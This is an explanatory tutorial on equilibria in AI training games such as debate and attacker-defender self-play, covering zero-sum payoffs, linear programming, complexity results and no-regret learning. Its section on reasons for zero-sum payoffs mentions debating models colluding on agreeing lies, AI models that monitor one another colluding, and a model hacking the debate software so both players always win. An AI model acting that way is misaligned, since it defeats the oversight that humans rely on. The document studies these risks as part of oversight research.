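# Why AI training games are made zero-sum: computing equilibria, and what shared payoffs change

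## Training games, payoffs and equilibria

In a training game, a developer trains AI models on rewards that depend on what other players do. The other players are usually models too, often copies of the same one. Training with copies is called self-play, and the strongest Go and chess programs were trained this way. Safety researchers have since applied the idea to tasks with no built-in score. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes debate, in which two models argue over a question and a human judge picks the winner. In attacker-defender training, one model writes prompts meant to provoke harmful output, and a second learns to answer them safely. In every game, the designer has to set the payoffs, which are the rewards each player gets for each possible outcome. Designers usually set them so that whatever one player wins, the other loses.

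The designer of a training game sets the payoffs and expects the models' behaviour to follow from them, rather than specifying that behaviour directly. The idea that links payoffs to behaviour is equilibrium, a state of play in which no player can do better by changing strategy alone. Training pushes each model towards higher reward, so if it settles anywhere, it should settle at an equilibrium. Researchers' guarantees about training games nearly always apply to the equilibrium.

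Leike and colleagues, in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), state that debate produces an aligned agent only if training converges to an equilibrium in which both copies of the agent try to help the user. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) contains a similar theorem that if an attacker and a defender model converge to an equilibrium, the defender's response to any prompt is safe. The paper acknowledges that exact equilibrium is hard to reach in practice, and the theorem doesn't cover a defender that stopped short of it.

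A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a given setting. The one outlined in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) needs to show that training has reached an approximate equilibrium of the debate game, and separately that a system at such an equilibrium makes few mistakes. A proof that equilibrium play is honest does little to show that a system is safe if its training never reached an equilibrium.

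### The author-critic game

A small game can illustrate most of the definitions. One model, the author, answers a question, and a second, the critic, either challenges the answer or accepts it. The author can be careful and state only what it has checked, or it can bluff. The designer gives the author 1 for a careful answer that survives a challenge or a bluff that the critic accepts. The author loses 1 if the critic challenges a bluff and gets 0 if the critic accepts a careful answer. The critic always receives the negative of the author's payoff. The payoff matrix has a row for each of the author's actions and a column for each of the critic's, with the author's payoff first in each cell.

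| | Critic challenges | Critic accepts |
|---|---|---|
| **Author is careful** | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |
| **Author bluffs** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

The two numbers in every cell add to zero, which makes this a zero-sum game.

A best response is a strategy that earns a player the most, given what the other player is doing. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, so neither player gains by changing alone. No single cell of the matrix is a Nash equilibrium. When the author is careful and the critic challenges, the critic loses 1 and would lose nothing by accepting. Once the critic accepts, the author does better to bluff, for 1 instead of 0. The critic then does better to challenge, which turns a loss of 1 into a gain of 1. Once the critic challenges, the author does better to be careful, which returns play to the first case.

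Irving and colleagues worry about much the same loop in debate training. Both models learn to be honest, then lose the ability to point out lies because they no longer encounter any. One of them then goes back to lying and wins for a while.

The players can escape the loop by randomising. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's actions; a pure strategy puts all the probability on one of them. For language models this is no great stretch, since a model normally samples its output and may treat the same question differently on different runs. Suppose the author is careful with probability 2/3 and the critic challenges with probability 1/3. The average payoffs are then:

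- author, careful: 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 0 = 1/3
- author, bluffing: 1/3 × (−1) + 2/3 × 1 = 1/3
- critic, challenging: 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3
- critic, accepting: 2/3 × 0 + 1/3 × (−1) = −1/3

Neither player can gain by shifting probability from one action to the other, so this pair of mixed strategies is a Nash equilibrium. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium in mixed strategies. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou say in *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* (2009) that the Nash equilibrium became the central concept of game theory because every such game has one.

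However, the equilibrium of a zero-sum game may not be what the designer wanted. Here the author still bluffs a third of the time. The designer can reduce this while keeping the game zero-sum by raising the penalty for a challenged bluff. If the author loses 8 and the critic gains 8, the author bluffs one time in ten at equilibrium. In general, with a penalty of L, the author bluffs with probability 1/(L + 2), which shrinks as L grows but never reaches zero.

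Real training will not reach 2/3 and 1/3 exactly, so theorists also use approximate equilibria, in which no player can gain more than a small amount, ε, by changing strategy alone. Suppose the author is careful 70% of the time and the critic challenges 30% of the time. The author could gain 0.07 by always bluffing and the critic could gain 0.03 by always accepting, so this is an approximate equilibrium with ε = 0.07.

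Daskalakis and colleagues warn that an approximate equilibrium may be far from any exact one. If every payoff in the author-critic game is divided by 100, no player can gain more than 0.02 by switching strategies, so every way of playing is an approximate equilibrium with ε = 0.02, including the one in which the author always bluffs. The designer therefore has to judge ε relative to the size of the payoffs. Even when ε is small by that measure, the designer still needs an argument that nearly optimal play is also nearly honest. Irving and colleagues admit that they hope this is true for debate but have no solid argument for it.

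Adding a fixed amount to one player's payoffs does not change a game's equilibria. If the critic in a zero-sum game received an extra 1 in every cell, the two payoffs would add to 1 instead of 0, but each player would still rank its actions the same way. Such a game is called constant-sum. A debate in which each model maximises its probability of winning is also constant-sum, because the two probabilities add to 1.

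In a general-sum game, the payoffs need not add to any fixed number. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two suspects can stay silent or inform on the other. Each does better by informing, whatever the other does, yet both do worse when both inform than when both stay silent. This can't happen in a two-player zero-sum game, because any outcome that is better for one player is worse for the other.

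### Easy problems and hard ones

Checking the author-critic equilibrium took four short sums. Finding an equilibrium is a different task. Computational complexity theory studies how the work needed for such tasks grows with the size of the input.

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if, on every input of length n, it finishes within c × nᵏ basic steps, for some fixed numbers c and k. *Computing Equilibria* (Roughgarden, 2009) compares 100n² with n!, the number of ways to put n things in order. At n = 10 the figures are 10,000 and about 3.6 million, and at n = 25 they are 62,500 and more than 10²⁵. Faster machines barely help with explosive growth. If the work doubles with each added item, a computer twice as fast can handle only one more item in the same time. P is the class of problems solvable in polynomial time.

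NP is the class of problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. In Roughgarden's example, a company with 150 employees, many of whom do not get along, wants a committee of fifteen with no two members at odds. A proposed committee has only 105 pairs of people to check, but a brute-force search would go through more than 10¹⁵ possible committees, and nobody knows a general method that is fundamentally faster. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem would prove that P = NP.

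Whether P = NP is still an open question, and it matters for training games because the known hardness results would no longer show that equilibria are hard to compute if P = NP. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous to publish* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reports that most computer scientists believe P ≠ NP, and quotes the theorist Scott Aaronson, who now feels that a proof is not far off. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Lance Fortnow advises readers not to expect AI to settle the question soon.

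Complexity theorists often study yes-or-no problems, in which an algorithm only has to report whether a solution exists, but computing a Nash equilibrium is a search problem, in which it has to produce one. Nash's theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists, so the yes-or-no version is trivial and all of the difficulty lies in the search. The usual proofs of NP-hardness rely on the possibility that no solution exists, so they do not carry over. Theorists instead classify the search using PPAD, a class that contains only search problems that always have a solution. Placing extra requirements on the equilibrium can make even the yes-or-no problem NP-hard. For example, Roughgarden shows that it is NP-hard to decide whether a two-player game has an equilibrium that gives both players at least a stated payoff.

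### Two reasons for zero-sum payoffs

The computational reason for zero-sum payoffs is that they make an equilibrium easier to find. Because of the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in the 1920s, linear programming (maximising a linear function subject to linear inequalities) can find an equilibrium of any two-player zero-sum game in polynomial time. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for general-sum games, and finding an equilibrium in them is PPAD-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in the class PPAD.

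The difficulty of computing equilibria matters for training language models, even though no one trains them by linear programming. Daskalakis and colleagues argue, in economic terms, that if the fastest computers would need lifetimes of the universe to find an equilibrium, it makes no sense to predict that real agents will reach it. The point applies with more force to training, which is itself a computation. A training method that quickly reached an equilibrium in every general-sum game would be the algorithm that theorists have failed to find for decades.

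This argument makes only a modest claim about guarantees, though. Hardness results concern the worst case, and plenty of general-sum games are easy to solve, including the prisoner's dilemma. For zero-sum games, "polynomial" means polynomial in the size of the payoff matrix. The author-critic matrix has four cells. If the author could instead write any text of 100 words from a vocabulary of 50,000, the matrix would have about 10⁴⁷⁰ rows, and an algorithm that had to read it would never finish. Buhl and colleagues run into this problem in their safety case. Their best evidence that training could find the debate equilibrium in reasonable time is a polynomial-time result for games whose payoffs fit in a table. They call that evidence weak and note that debate is not such a game.

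The number of players also matters. Irving and colleagues mention the contrast between P and PPAD only when they consider a version of debate with more than two players. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) studies a game that is constant-sum with two players, and reports that with more than two, the usual self-play methods are not generally guaranteed to converge to a Nash equilibrium.

Apart from running time, designers have an incentive reason to make the game zero-sum, because a critic is useful to them only as long as it is rewarded for exposing the author's errors. Irving and colleagues consider rewarding both debaters when both are honest, which would make the game general-sum. They object that nobody can define honesty in advance well enough to reward it. In practice, the reward would go to debaters whose statements look honest, and two models could collect it by telling lies that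 agree with each other. The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda *Economic Theory and Game Theory* also lists collusion as an open problem for safety methods in which AI models monitor one another. Designing the payoffs to be zero-sum doesn't guarantee that they stay that way. Irving and colleagues also describe a model that hacks the debate software from inside, so that both players win every time.

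A payoff scheme can satisfy one of these reasons and completely fail the other. Suppose the designer paid the author and the critic the same amount in every cell. Finding an equilibrium would be trivial, because the cell with the largest payoff is always an equilibrium. But the scheme would be useless for training a critic, because the critic would never have a reason of its own to object. With three players, the payoffs can add to zero in every outcome while two of the players still gain together at the expense of the third.

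The case for zero-sum training games therefore depends on whether training reaches an equilibrium with zero-sum payoffs but fails to with others, and on whether the players remain opponents once they can gain by cooperating.

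## Solving a zero-sum game by linear programming

In 1928 John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem. It implies that a player in a two-player zero-sum game loses nothing by announcing its mixed strategy before the opponent chooses. The opponent learns the probabilities but still has to guess the action.

Pure strategies offer no such protection. In the author-critic game, a careful answer earns the author 1 if the critic challenges it and 0 if the critic accepts it, while a bluff earns −1 if challenged and 1 if accepted. If the author has to announce a single action first, it can guarantee only 0, by being careful. If the critic has to announce first, the author can always get 1. With optimal mixed strategies, the author gets 1/3 on average, whoever announces first.

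For the general statement, let aᵢⱼ be the first player's payoff when it takes action i and the opponent takes action j. The first player mixes its actions with probabilities x₁, x₂ and so on, and the opponent uses y₁, y₂ and so on. The expected payoff f(x, y) is the sum of xᵢ × aᵢⱼ × yⱼ over all cells of the matrix. The theorem is then:

max over x of min over y of f(x, y) = min over y of max over x of f(x, y)

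The first player commits first on the left side of the equation, and the opponent commits first on the right. Both sides equal the value of the game.

Daskalakis, in *Computational Complexity in Games and Auctions*, states von Neumann's theorem not just for matrices but for any continuous payoff that is convex in the minimiser's choice and concave in the maximiser's, as long as both choose from compact convex sets (closed, bounded sets that contain every mixture of their points). Mixed strategies meet these conditions, but a bare list of actions doesn't, and payoffs written in terms of a neural network's parameters generally don't either.

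### The two linear programs

The inner minimum is easy to compute. Once the author fixes its probabilities, the payoff against any mixed strategy of the critic is an average of the payoffs against the critic's individual actions. An average can't be lower than the smallest number in it, so the critic always has a pure best response, and the author needs to consider only the critic's two individual actions.

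Let p be the probability that the author is careful. Against a critic that always challenges, the author earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. Against one that always accepts, it earns 1 − p. The author wants the smaller of these two amounts to be as large as possible. Taking the smaller of two amounts is not a linear operation, but a new variable v, which stands for the amount the author can guarantee, makes the problem linear:

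- maximise v
- subject to 2p − 1 ≥ v, 1 − p ≥ v and 0 ≤ p ≤ 1

As p grows, 2p − 1 rises and 1 − p falls, so the best p is where they are equal, at p = 2/3, which gives v = 1/3. In a larger game, the program has a probability xᵢ for each of the player's actions i and a constraint x₁a₁ⱼ + x₂a₂ⱼ + … ≥ v for each opposing action j. The probabilities must also be non-negative and add to 1.

The critic has a program of its own. If it challenges with probability q, a careful author earns q and a bluffing author earns 1 − 2q. The critic wants the lowest ceiling w on the author's payoff:

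- minimise w
- subject to q ≤ w, 1 − 2q ≤ w and 0 ≤ q ≤ 1

The solution is q = 1/3 and w = 1/3, so the two players solved separate problems and arrived at the same number. Daskalakis works through a similar game in which two election candidates each choose an issue to campaign on. One candidate can guarantee 1/7 and the other −1/7, and Daskalakis jokingly calls the match a miracle because neither calculation uses the other. The match follows from linear programming duality, a connection Daskalakis credits to George Dantzig in the 1940s.

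Duality gives a way to prove that the author can't do better than 1/3. Adding one third of the constraint v ≤ 2p − 1 to two thirds of the constraint v ≤ 1 − p gives v ≤ (2p − 1)/3 + 2(1 − p)/3 = 1/3. The p cancels, so the bound holds for every strategy the author might choose. The weights, 1/3 and 2/3, are the critic's mixed strategy. Any other weights, q and 1 − q, also give a valid bound, equal to the larger of q and 1 − 2q. The critic's program finds the weights that give the lowest bound.

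Every linear program that maximises something has a partner of this kind, called its dual, whose solution gives the weights on the constraints that prove the tightest upper bound. The strong duality theorem states that if the original program has a finite optimum, the tightest bound equals that optimum. A game's program always has a finite optimum because every mixed strategy guarantees some payoff, and no strategy can guarantee more than the largest payoff in the matrix. The highest v therefore equals the lowest w, which is the minimax theorem.

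Raising the penalty for a challenged bluff also makes the critic challenge less often. With a penalty of L, the solution to the critic's program is to challenge with probability 1/(L + 2), the same probability with which the author bluffs. A designer who suppresses bluffing this way therefore gives the critic less practice at catching it, which could set off the relapse into lying that Irving and colleagues worry about.

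### Certificates and exchangeable equilibria

Anyone can check a proposed solution without knowing how the players found it. The author's strategy guarantees the author a minimum payoff, and the critic's strategy limits the author to a maximum payoff. If the two payoffs are equal, neither player can do better, so each strategy proves that the other is optimal.

When the amounts differ, the gap measures how far the pair is from equilibrium. In the earlier approximate equilibrium, with a 70% chance of a careful answer and a 30% chance of a challenge, the author's strategy guarantees 0.3 and the critic's holds the author to at most 0.4, so the value lies between the two. The gap of 0.1 is also the total the two players could gain if each switched to a best response to the other's current strategy. Researchers call this total the pair's exploitability. It is zero only at an equilibrium, and a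 designer can compute it without knowing the equilibrium.

Calculating exploitability requires true best responses. Finding one takes only a check of two actions in a two-by-two game, but for language models it requires a search over texts. A trained adversary can miss weaknesses in that search, so its failure to find one doesn't prove that none exists, and any gain it does find is a lower bound on the exploitability.

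A zero-sum game may have many equilibria, but they all give the same payoff. Suppose (x, y) and (x′, y′) are both equilibria. The opponent can't lower the first player's payoff by switching from y to y′, so f(x, y) ≤ f(x, y′). The first player can't raise its payoff by switching from x′ to x, so f(x, y′) ≤ f(x′, y′). Together these give f(x, y) ≤ f(x′, y′). Swapping the roles of the two equilibria gives the reverse inequality, so the two payoffs are equal, and f(x, y′), which lies between them, has the same value.

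Equilibrium strategies from different pairs can therefore be combined. Suppose x comes from one equilibrium and y′ from another. Playing x guarantees the first player at least the value of the game, and playing y′ holds the first player to at most that value, so the first player earns exactly the value when x meets y′. Neither player can do better by switching strategies alone, so (x, y′) is also an equilibrium.

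In a general-sum game, combining strategies from different equilibria may not produce an equilibrium. Two drivers who approach each other on a narrow road are safe if both keep left or both keep right, and each of these is an equilibrium. If one keeps left and the other keeps right, they crash. In a zero-sum game, a developer could pair a defender from one training run with an attacker from another, and if each strategy belonged to some equilibrium, the new pair would be an equilibrium too. More usefully, the defender would keep its guaranteed payoff against any attacker, including those it was never trained against.

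The guarantee covers the payoff but constrains behaviour only loosely. If the author in the author-critic game gains a third action, hedging, which earns it 1/3 whether or not the critic challenges, the value doesn't change, because the critic's old strategy still holds the author to 1/3. But always hedging is now optimal for the author, and so is bluffing a third of the time or any mixture of the two. A designer therefore can't tell from the value how often the author will bluff.

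If the matrix is small, the designer can choose among the optimal strategies directly. They are the solutions of the original constraints with v fixed at 1/3, and a second linear program can find the one with the least bluffing. In a general-sum game, choosing among equilibria this way can be NP-hard. Training on the payoffs alone doesn't select for less bluffing, though, because the rewards don't favour the author that hedges. The designer would have to change the payoffs, for example by taking a small amount from the author for every bluff and giving it to the critic.

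### The cost of solving the program

The constraints of a linear program define a region with flat sides, and in a game's program some corner of that region is always optimal. Dantzig's simplex method moves from corner to corner along the edges. It usually works well, but on November 24, 2026 OpenAI disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a short path along the edges always connects any two corners. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that this rules out a polynomial-time guarantee for the textbook simplex method, but expects little practical effect. The smallest counterexample has dimension 10 to the power 10¹⁹, and real solvers don't follow the textbook method exactly. Slightly perturbing the constraints gives a version of simplex that provably runs in polynomial time.

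Other methods are guaranteed to run in polynomial time. Leonid Khachiyan proved this in 1979 for the ellipsoid method, which encloses the possible solutions in an ellipsoid and repeatedly shrinks its volume. In 1984 Narendra Karmarkar introduced interior-point methods, which move through the inside of the region. Many add a term to the objective that keeps the search away from the boundary, then gradually reduce that term so the search approaches the optimum.

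The best known running-time bounds for general linear programs come from interior-point methods and depend on two numbers that describe how fast matrices can be multiplied. The exponent ω is the smallest power for which two n-by-n matrices can be multiplied in about n^ω operations. The exponent α is the largest power for which an n-by-n^α matrix can be multiplied by an n^α-by-n matrix in about n² operations.

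Dadush, Végh and Zambelli (2026) list the fastest methods in *On finding exact solutions of linear programs in the oracle model*. For a program with m constraints whose data take B bits to write down, the fastest deterministic method takes about B × mᵏ operations, ignoring logarithmic factors, where k is the largest of ω, 2.5 − α/2 and 2 + 1/6. For a randomised method, the last term is 2 + 1/18 instead. When the best known values were about 2.37 for ω and 0.31 for α, ω was the largest term in both bounds.

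OpenAI has since proved that ω is exactly 9/4. Shpilka (2026), in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*, gives an explicit method that achieves the upper bound, and the matching lower bound followed on November 24. With ω at 2.25 and α at 0.31, k is about 2.345, because 2.5 − α/2 is now the largest term in the formula. For a program with a million constraints, lowering k from 2.37 to 2.345 is an improvement of about 1.4 times, ignoring constants. An α of 1/2 or more would lower k to 9/4. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, notes that OpenAI's computer-checked results include exact ones for rectangular matrices, so the old figure for α may be out of date too. These particular bounds can't go below 9/4 in any case, and Maier expects no change to practical computing.

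All of these running times grow with B, the number of bits in the data. A strongly polynomial algorithm avoids this. *Solving Classes of Linear Programs with Strongly Polynomial Straight Line Complexity* (Dadush, Koh and colleagues, 2026) defines it as one whose number of additions, multiplications, divisions and comparisons depends only on the number of variables and constraints. The intermediate numbers must also stay polynomial in length. The mathematician Stephen Smale listed finding such an algorithm among his problems for the 21st century, and on October 20, 2026 Dadush and co-authors still described it as an outstanding open question. They also noted the known obstacle that, on some families of programs, no interior-point method that follows the usual path can be strongly polynomial.

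OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm five weeks later. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False* (Kalai, 2026) discusses both the algorithm and the disproof. The number of arithmetic steps needed to solve a zero-sum game no longer depends on the size or precision of the payoffs, so a designer could set the penalty for a rare disaster at a trillion without adding steps. The number of steps still depends on the size of the matrix as much as before.

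Designers who can accept an approximate equilibrium can also use algorithms that access the payoff matrix only by multiplying it by one player's mixed strategy. Each multiplication gives the expected payoff of every action the other player could take. *Nearly-Tight Oracle Complexity of Packing and Covering Linear Programs* (2026) cites a method by Ishani Karmarkar, Liam O'Carroll and Aaron Sidford that solves matrix games with a near-optimal number of these multiplications.

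### Turning linear programs into games

Solving zero-sum games takes a tool about as powerful as linear programming, because almost any linear program can be rewritten as a zero-sum game. Dantzig showed this in 1951, and a small program is enough to illustrate the method.

Suppose we want to maximise 3x subject to 2x ≤ 4 and x ≥ 0. The answer is x = 2, which gives 6. The dual puts a weight y on the constraint and minimises 4y subject to 2y ≥ 3 and y ≥ 0, so y = 3/2, which also gives 6. In Dantzig's game, both players have the same three actions, one for y, one for x and a third, t, that sets the scale. The table shows the row player's payoffs.

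| | y | x | t |
|---|---|---|---|
| **y** | 0 | 2 | −4 |
| **x** | −2 | 0 | 3 |
| **t** | 4 | −3 | 0 |

The game is a version of rock-paper-scissors with uneven stakes. Both players are in the same position, so its value is 0, and an optimal strategy must keep every opposing action from earning more than 0. For row y, this means 2x − 4t ≤ 0. Dividing by t gives 2(x/t) ≤ 4, the constraint of the original program. Row x gives the constraint of the dual in the same way. The last row requires the dual's objective to be no higher than the original's, which by duality happens only when both are optimal. The optimal strategy plays y with probability 1/3, x with probability 4/9 and t with probability 2/9. Dividing the probabilities of x and y by that of t gives the solutions of the two programs, x = 2 and y = 3/2.

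The division fails if the optimal strategy gives t zero probability. Dantzig pointed out this gap, and Ilan Adler closed it in 2013 with a reduction that covers this case. Solving zero-sum games in general is therefore about as hard as linear programming, so a much faster method for either would give a much faster method for the other.

### Solutions without randomising

Zero-sum payoffs alone don't make a game easy to solve. The linear programs above also rely on mixed strategies, which replace a choice among separate actions with a choice of probabilities that can vary continuously. In the early 1950s Lloyd Shapley proposed a solution that doesn't use probabilities, and it is hard to compute.

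Shapley had each player narrow down its list of actions. A pair of lists is acceptable if, for every action a player leaves out, the player has kept one that does at least as well against every action on the opponent's list. A weak saddle is an acceptable pair that contains no smaller acceptable pair. In the author-critic game, the only weak saddle is the whole matrix, because for each player, either action can be strictly better than the other, depending on what the opponent does.

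Brandt, Brill and Suksompong (2026) prove in *The Computational Complexity of Weak Saddles in Zero-Sum Games* that finding a weak saddle of a zero-sum game is NP-hard, even when every payoff is 0 or 1. Weak saddles of zero-sum games behave much like equilibria. If a game has two of them, the row list from one and the column list from the other also form a weak saddle. Their row lists are equally long, and so are their column lists. These properties resemble the minimax theorem, which had suggested that an efficient algorithm might exist.

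Brandt and colleagues start their proof from satisfiability, the standard NP-hard problem. A formula contains n true-or-false variables and a set of clauses, each listing some variables or their negations. The task is to choose truth values so that every clause contains at least one true item. They build a game with a column for every variable and every negation, and a row for every variable and every clause. The row player gets 0 if the column is the row's variable or its negation, or appears in the row's clause, and 1 otherwise.

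In this game, the columns of any weak saddle must include at least one item for every variable and at least one from every clause. If the formula has a solution, the n true items of that solution are the columns of some weak saddle. All weak saddles have the same number of columns, which is the property that made them look tractable, so every weak saddle then has exactly n columns. That leaves room for only one item per variable, so the columns of any weak saddle give a solution to the formula. An algorithm that found weak saddles quickly would therefore solve satisfiability quickly.

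Shapley gave a polynomial-time algorithm for finding strict saddles, which use a stricter comparison between actions. Weak saddles are also easy to find by solving a series of linear programs if the game is symmetric and two different actions never tie.

### Games too large to write down

Solving a game by linear programming requires its payoff matrix, and in a game with several turns the matrix can have far more entries than the game has possible endings. Suppose two debaters alternate for ten turns and choose between two statements each time. The debate has only 1,024 possible endings, but the matrix has a row or column for each pure strategy, which is a complete plan with a choice for every situation a debater might face. The first speaker can face 341 situations, so it has 2³⁴¹ pure strategies, which is more than 10¹⁰².

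If both debaters see everything, they can solve this game by working backwards from the endings. This doesn't work when information is hidden, because a player may not know which situation it is in. In the 1990s Daphne Koller, Nimrod Megiddo and Bernhard von Stengel developed the sequence form, which makes it possible to solve such games with a linear program about as large as the game tree.

Suppose an author that has bluffed and been challenged can either retract or defend the answer. The probability that it bluffs and then defends is the product of two probabilities it controls, and a product of variables is not linear. The sequence form avoids this by using the product itself as a variable. The author chooses weights c for being careful, b for bluffing, r for bluffing and then being ready to retract, and d for bluffing and then being ready to defend. The weights must satisfy linear conditions: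 they are non-negative, c + b = 1, and r + d = b. Dividing d by b gives the probability of defending after a bluff.

The expected payoff is the sum, over all endings, of the author's weight times the critic's weight times the payoff times the probability of any chance events. When the critic's strategy is fixed, this sum is linear in the author's weights, so duality works as before. In the ten-turn debate, the first speaker needs 683 weights instead of more than 10¹⁰² probabilities. In the 2000s, Andrew Gilpin and Tuomas Sandholm merged strategically equivalent situations in Rhode Island Hold'em, a simplified form of poker whose tree has about 3.1 billion nodes, and then used this method to solve it.

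The sequence form requires perfect recall, meaning that each player remembers its own earlier moves and everything it has learned. Koller and Megiddo proved that solving a zero-sum game without perfect recall is NP-hard. This affects training games with teams, because teammates who can't share what they know act like a single player without perfect recall.

Some games that go on forever also have compact solutions. In a mean-payoff game, a token moves around a network of points joined by arrows. At each point one of the players, or chance, picks the next arrow, and the payoff is the long-run average reward per step. A player who controls 50 points with two arrows each has 2⁵⁰ fixed plans, yet Kalai reports a polynomial-time algorithm for zero-sum stochastic games in which both players see everything. *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* (Lu, Xiao and Fang, 2026) adapts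 a construction from OpenAI's linear programming paper to get a strongly polynomial algorithm when the number of chance points is fixed. The running time grows extremely fast with that number but doesn't depend on the size of the rewards.

Training games between language models rarely have such a convenient structure. The tree of possible texts is exponentially large, so a method that takes time polynomial in the size of the tree is still too slow. The designer describes the payoffs with a short program, such as a reward model, that takes the players' texts and returns a score. Theorists call a game described this way a succinct game.

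Computing the exact value of a succinct zero-sum game is EXP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem solvable in exponential time. Some of those problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, so computing the exact value has none either, even if P = NP. Approximating the value is NP-hard even when only one player has a choice to make. In one such game, the author writes down truth values for a formula's variables, the critic does nothing, and the author's payoff is 1 if the formula comes out true and 0 otherwise. The value is 1 if the formula can be made true and 0 if it can't, so even a rough estimate would show which is the case. Zero-sum payoffs remove the difficulty of reconciling two players' interests, but each player still has to find good texts.

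Approximation is nevertheless easier. Lance Fortnow and three co-authors showed in 2005 that a randomised algorithm with access to a solver for NP problems can find nearly optimal strategies in polynomial time. Richard Lipton and Neal Young proved in 1994 that these strategies can also be simple. A player can draw k actions at random from an optimal strategy and play each of them equally often. If the payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the chance that this sample does worse than the optimal strategy by more than ε against a particular opposing action is at most e^(−2kε²). With N opposing actions, some sample of about ln(N)/(2ε²) actions must therefore come within ε of the game's value against all of them. If opponents can write any text of 100 words from a vocabulary of 50,000, about 54,000 actions are enough for ε = 0.1.

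The argument proves that such a mixture exists, but it samples from an optimal strategy that nobody has. A player can instead build a mixture over many rounds by responding to what its opponent has done so far. Daskalakis notes that a wide class of these methods, known as no-regret learning, converges to equilibrium payoffs in two-player zero-sum games.

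## Reaching the equilibrium by repeated training

Developers train models through repeated play rather than by solving a linear program. In each round, two models play, each receives a reward, and an update to each model makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. The updates don't use the payoff matrix, and each model's opponent keeps changing. In a zero-sum game, this can still lead to an equilibrium if both players end up with low regret.

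A player's regret is how much more it would have earned if it had played the best single action in every round, against the same moves by its opponent. Suppose the critic challenged in 40 of 100 rounds and the author earned 10 points in total. Always being careful would have earned the author 40 points, and always bluffing would have earned 60 − 40 = 20. The author's regret is 40 − 10 = 30, or 0.3 per round.

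### Multiplicative weights

The standard method for keeping regret low is multiplicative weights. *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method* (Arora, Hazan and Kale, 2012) describes it as an idea that researchers in several fields discovered independently. Each action starts with a weight of 1, and the player chooses actions with probability proportional to their weights. After every round, the player multiplies each action's weight by e^(ηg), where g is what that action would have earned in the round and η is the learning rate.

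If there are m actions and payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the regret after T rounds is at most ln(m)/η + Tη/8. Koehler (2026), in *Playing games with the exponentially weighted forecaster*, proves this by tracking the total weight:

1. The total weight starts at m.
2. If the player's expected payoff in a round is g, the total weight grows by a factor of at most e^(ηg + η²/8) in that round. This follows from Hoeffding's lemma, a standard bound on averages of exponentials.
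3. If the player earns G over all T rounds, the total weight therefore ends at no more than m × e^(ηG + Tη²/8).
4. If the best single action would have earned G*, its weight alone ends at e^(ηG*), so the total weight is at least that.
5. Taking logarithms and dividing by η gives G* − G ≤ ln(m)/η + Tη/8.

The proof assumes nothing about how the opponent plays. Raising the learning rate η shrinks the first term of the bound but increases the second. The bound is smallest when η = √(8 ln(m)/T), which gives an average regret of at most √(ln(m)/(2T)). This limit falls towards zero as T grows.

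### From low regret to equilibrium

Suppose each player's average regret is at most ε. Let f(x, y) be the author's expected payoff, and let x̄ and ȳ be the two players' average strategies over all rounds. Let g now stand for the author's average payoff per round.

1. By the author's regret bound, no fixed strategy x would have earned it more than g + ε on average. Because f is linear in the critic's strategy, the average payoff of x against all the critic's past strategies is its payoff against their average. So f(x, ȳ) ≤ g + ε for every x.
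2. **This step uses zero-sum payoffs.** The critic's payoff is −f, so it averaged exactly −g. Its regret bound then gives −f(x̄, y) ≤ −g + ε, or f(x̄, y) ≥ g − ε, for every y.
3. Setting y = ȳ in step 2 gives f(x̄, ȳ) ≥ g − ε. With step 1, this means f(x, ȳ) ≤ f(x̄, ȳ) + 2ε, so the author can't gain more than 2ε by leaving x̄.
4. Setting x = x̄ in step 1 gives f(x̄, ȳ) ≤ g + ε. With step 2, this means f(x̄, y) ≥ f(x̄, ȳ) − 2ε, so the critic can't gain more than 2ε either.

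The average strategies are therefore a 2ε-approximate equilibrium. In a general-sum game, step 3 would fail because the critic's regret would limit only what the critic could gain and would give no lower bound on the author's payoff f(x̄, ȳ).

Since ε can be as small as we like, a similar argument proves the minimax theorem without linear programming duality. Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire gave such a proof in *Adaptive Game Playing Using Multiplicative Weights*.

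With multiplicative weights, neither player can gain more than δ by deviating from the average strategies once the number of rounds T reaches 2 ln(m)/δ². If each player has 1,000 actions and δ is 0.01, that takes about 138,000 rounds. In the earlier game with 100-word texts, reaching a δ of 0.1 takes about 216,000 rounds. That many rounds is feasible, but the player would have to update about 10⁴⁷⁰ weights in each one.

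### Current strategies can cycle

The proof covers only the averages, and the current strategies may behave very differently. In the author-critic game, suppose both players start at 50% and use η = ln 2, so that each point of payoff doubles an action's weight. In the first round, being careful earns 0.5 on average and bluffing earns 0. The weight of being careful rises to 2^0.5 ≈ 1.41, and its probability rises to 1.41/2.41, or 59%. The critic's probability of challenging also rises to 59%. The table shows the later rounds.

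| Round | Author careful | Critic challenges | Author's average so far | Critic's average so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 81% | 61% | 65% | 58% |
| 7 | 93% | 30% | 76% | 51% |
| 10 | 86% | 8% | 80% | 40% |
| 13 | 53% | 4% | 77% | 32% |
| 16 | 17% | 20% | 68% | 28% |
| 19 | 27% | 86% | 60% | 34% |

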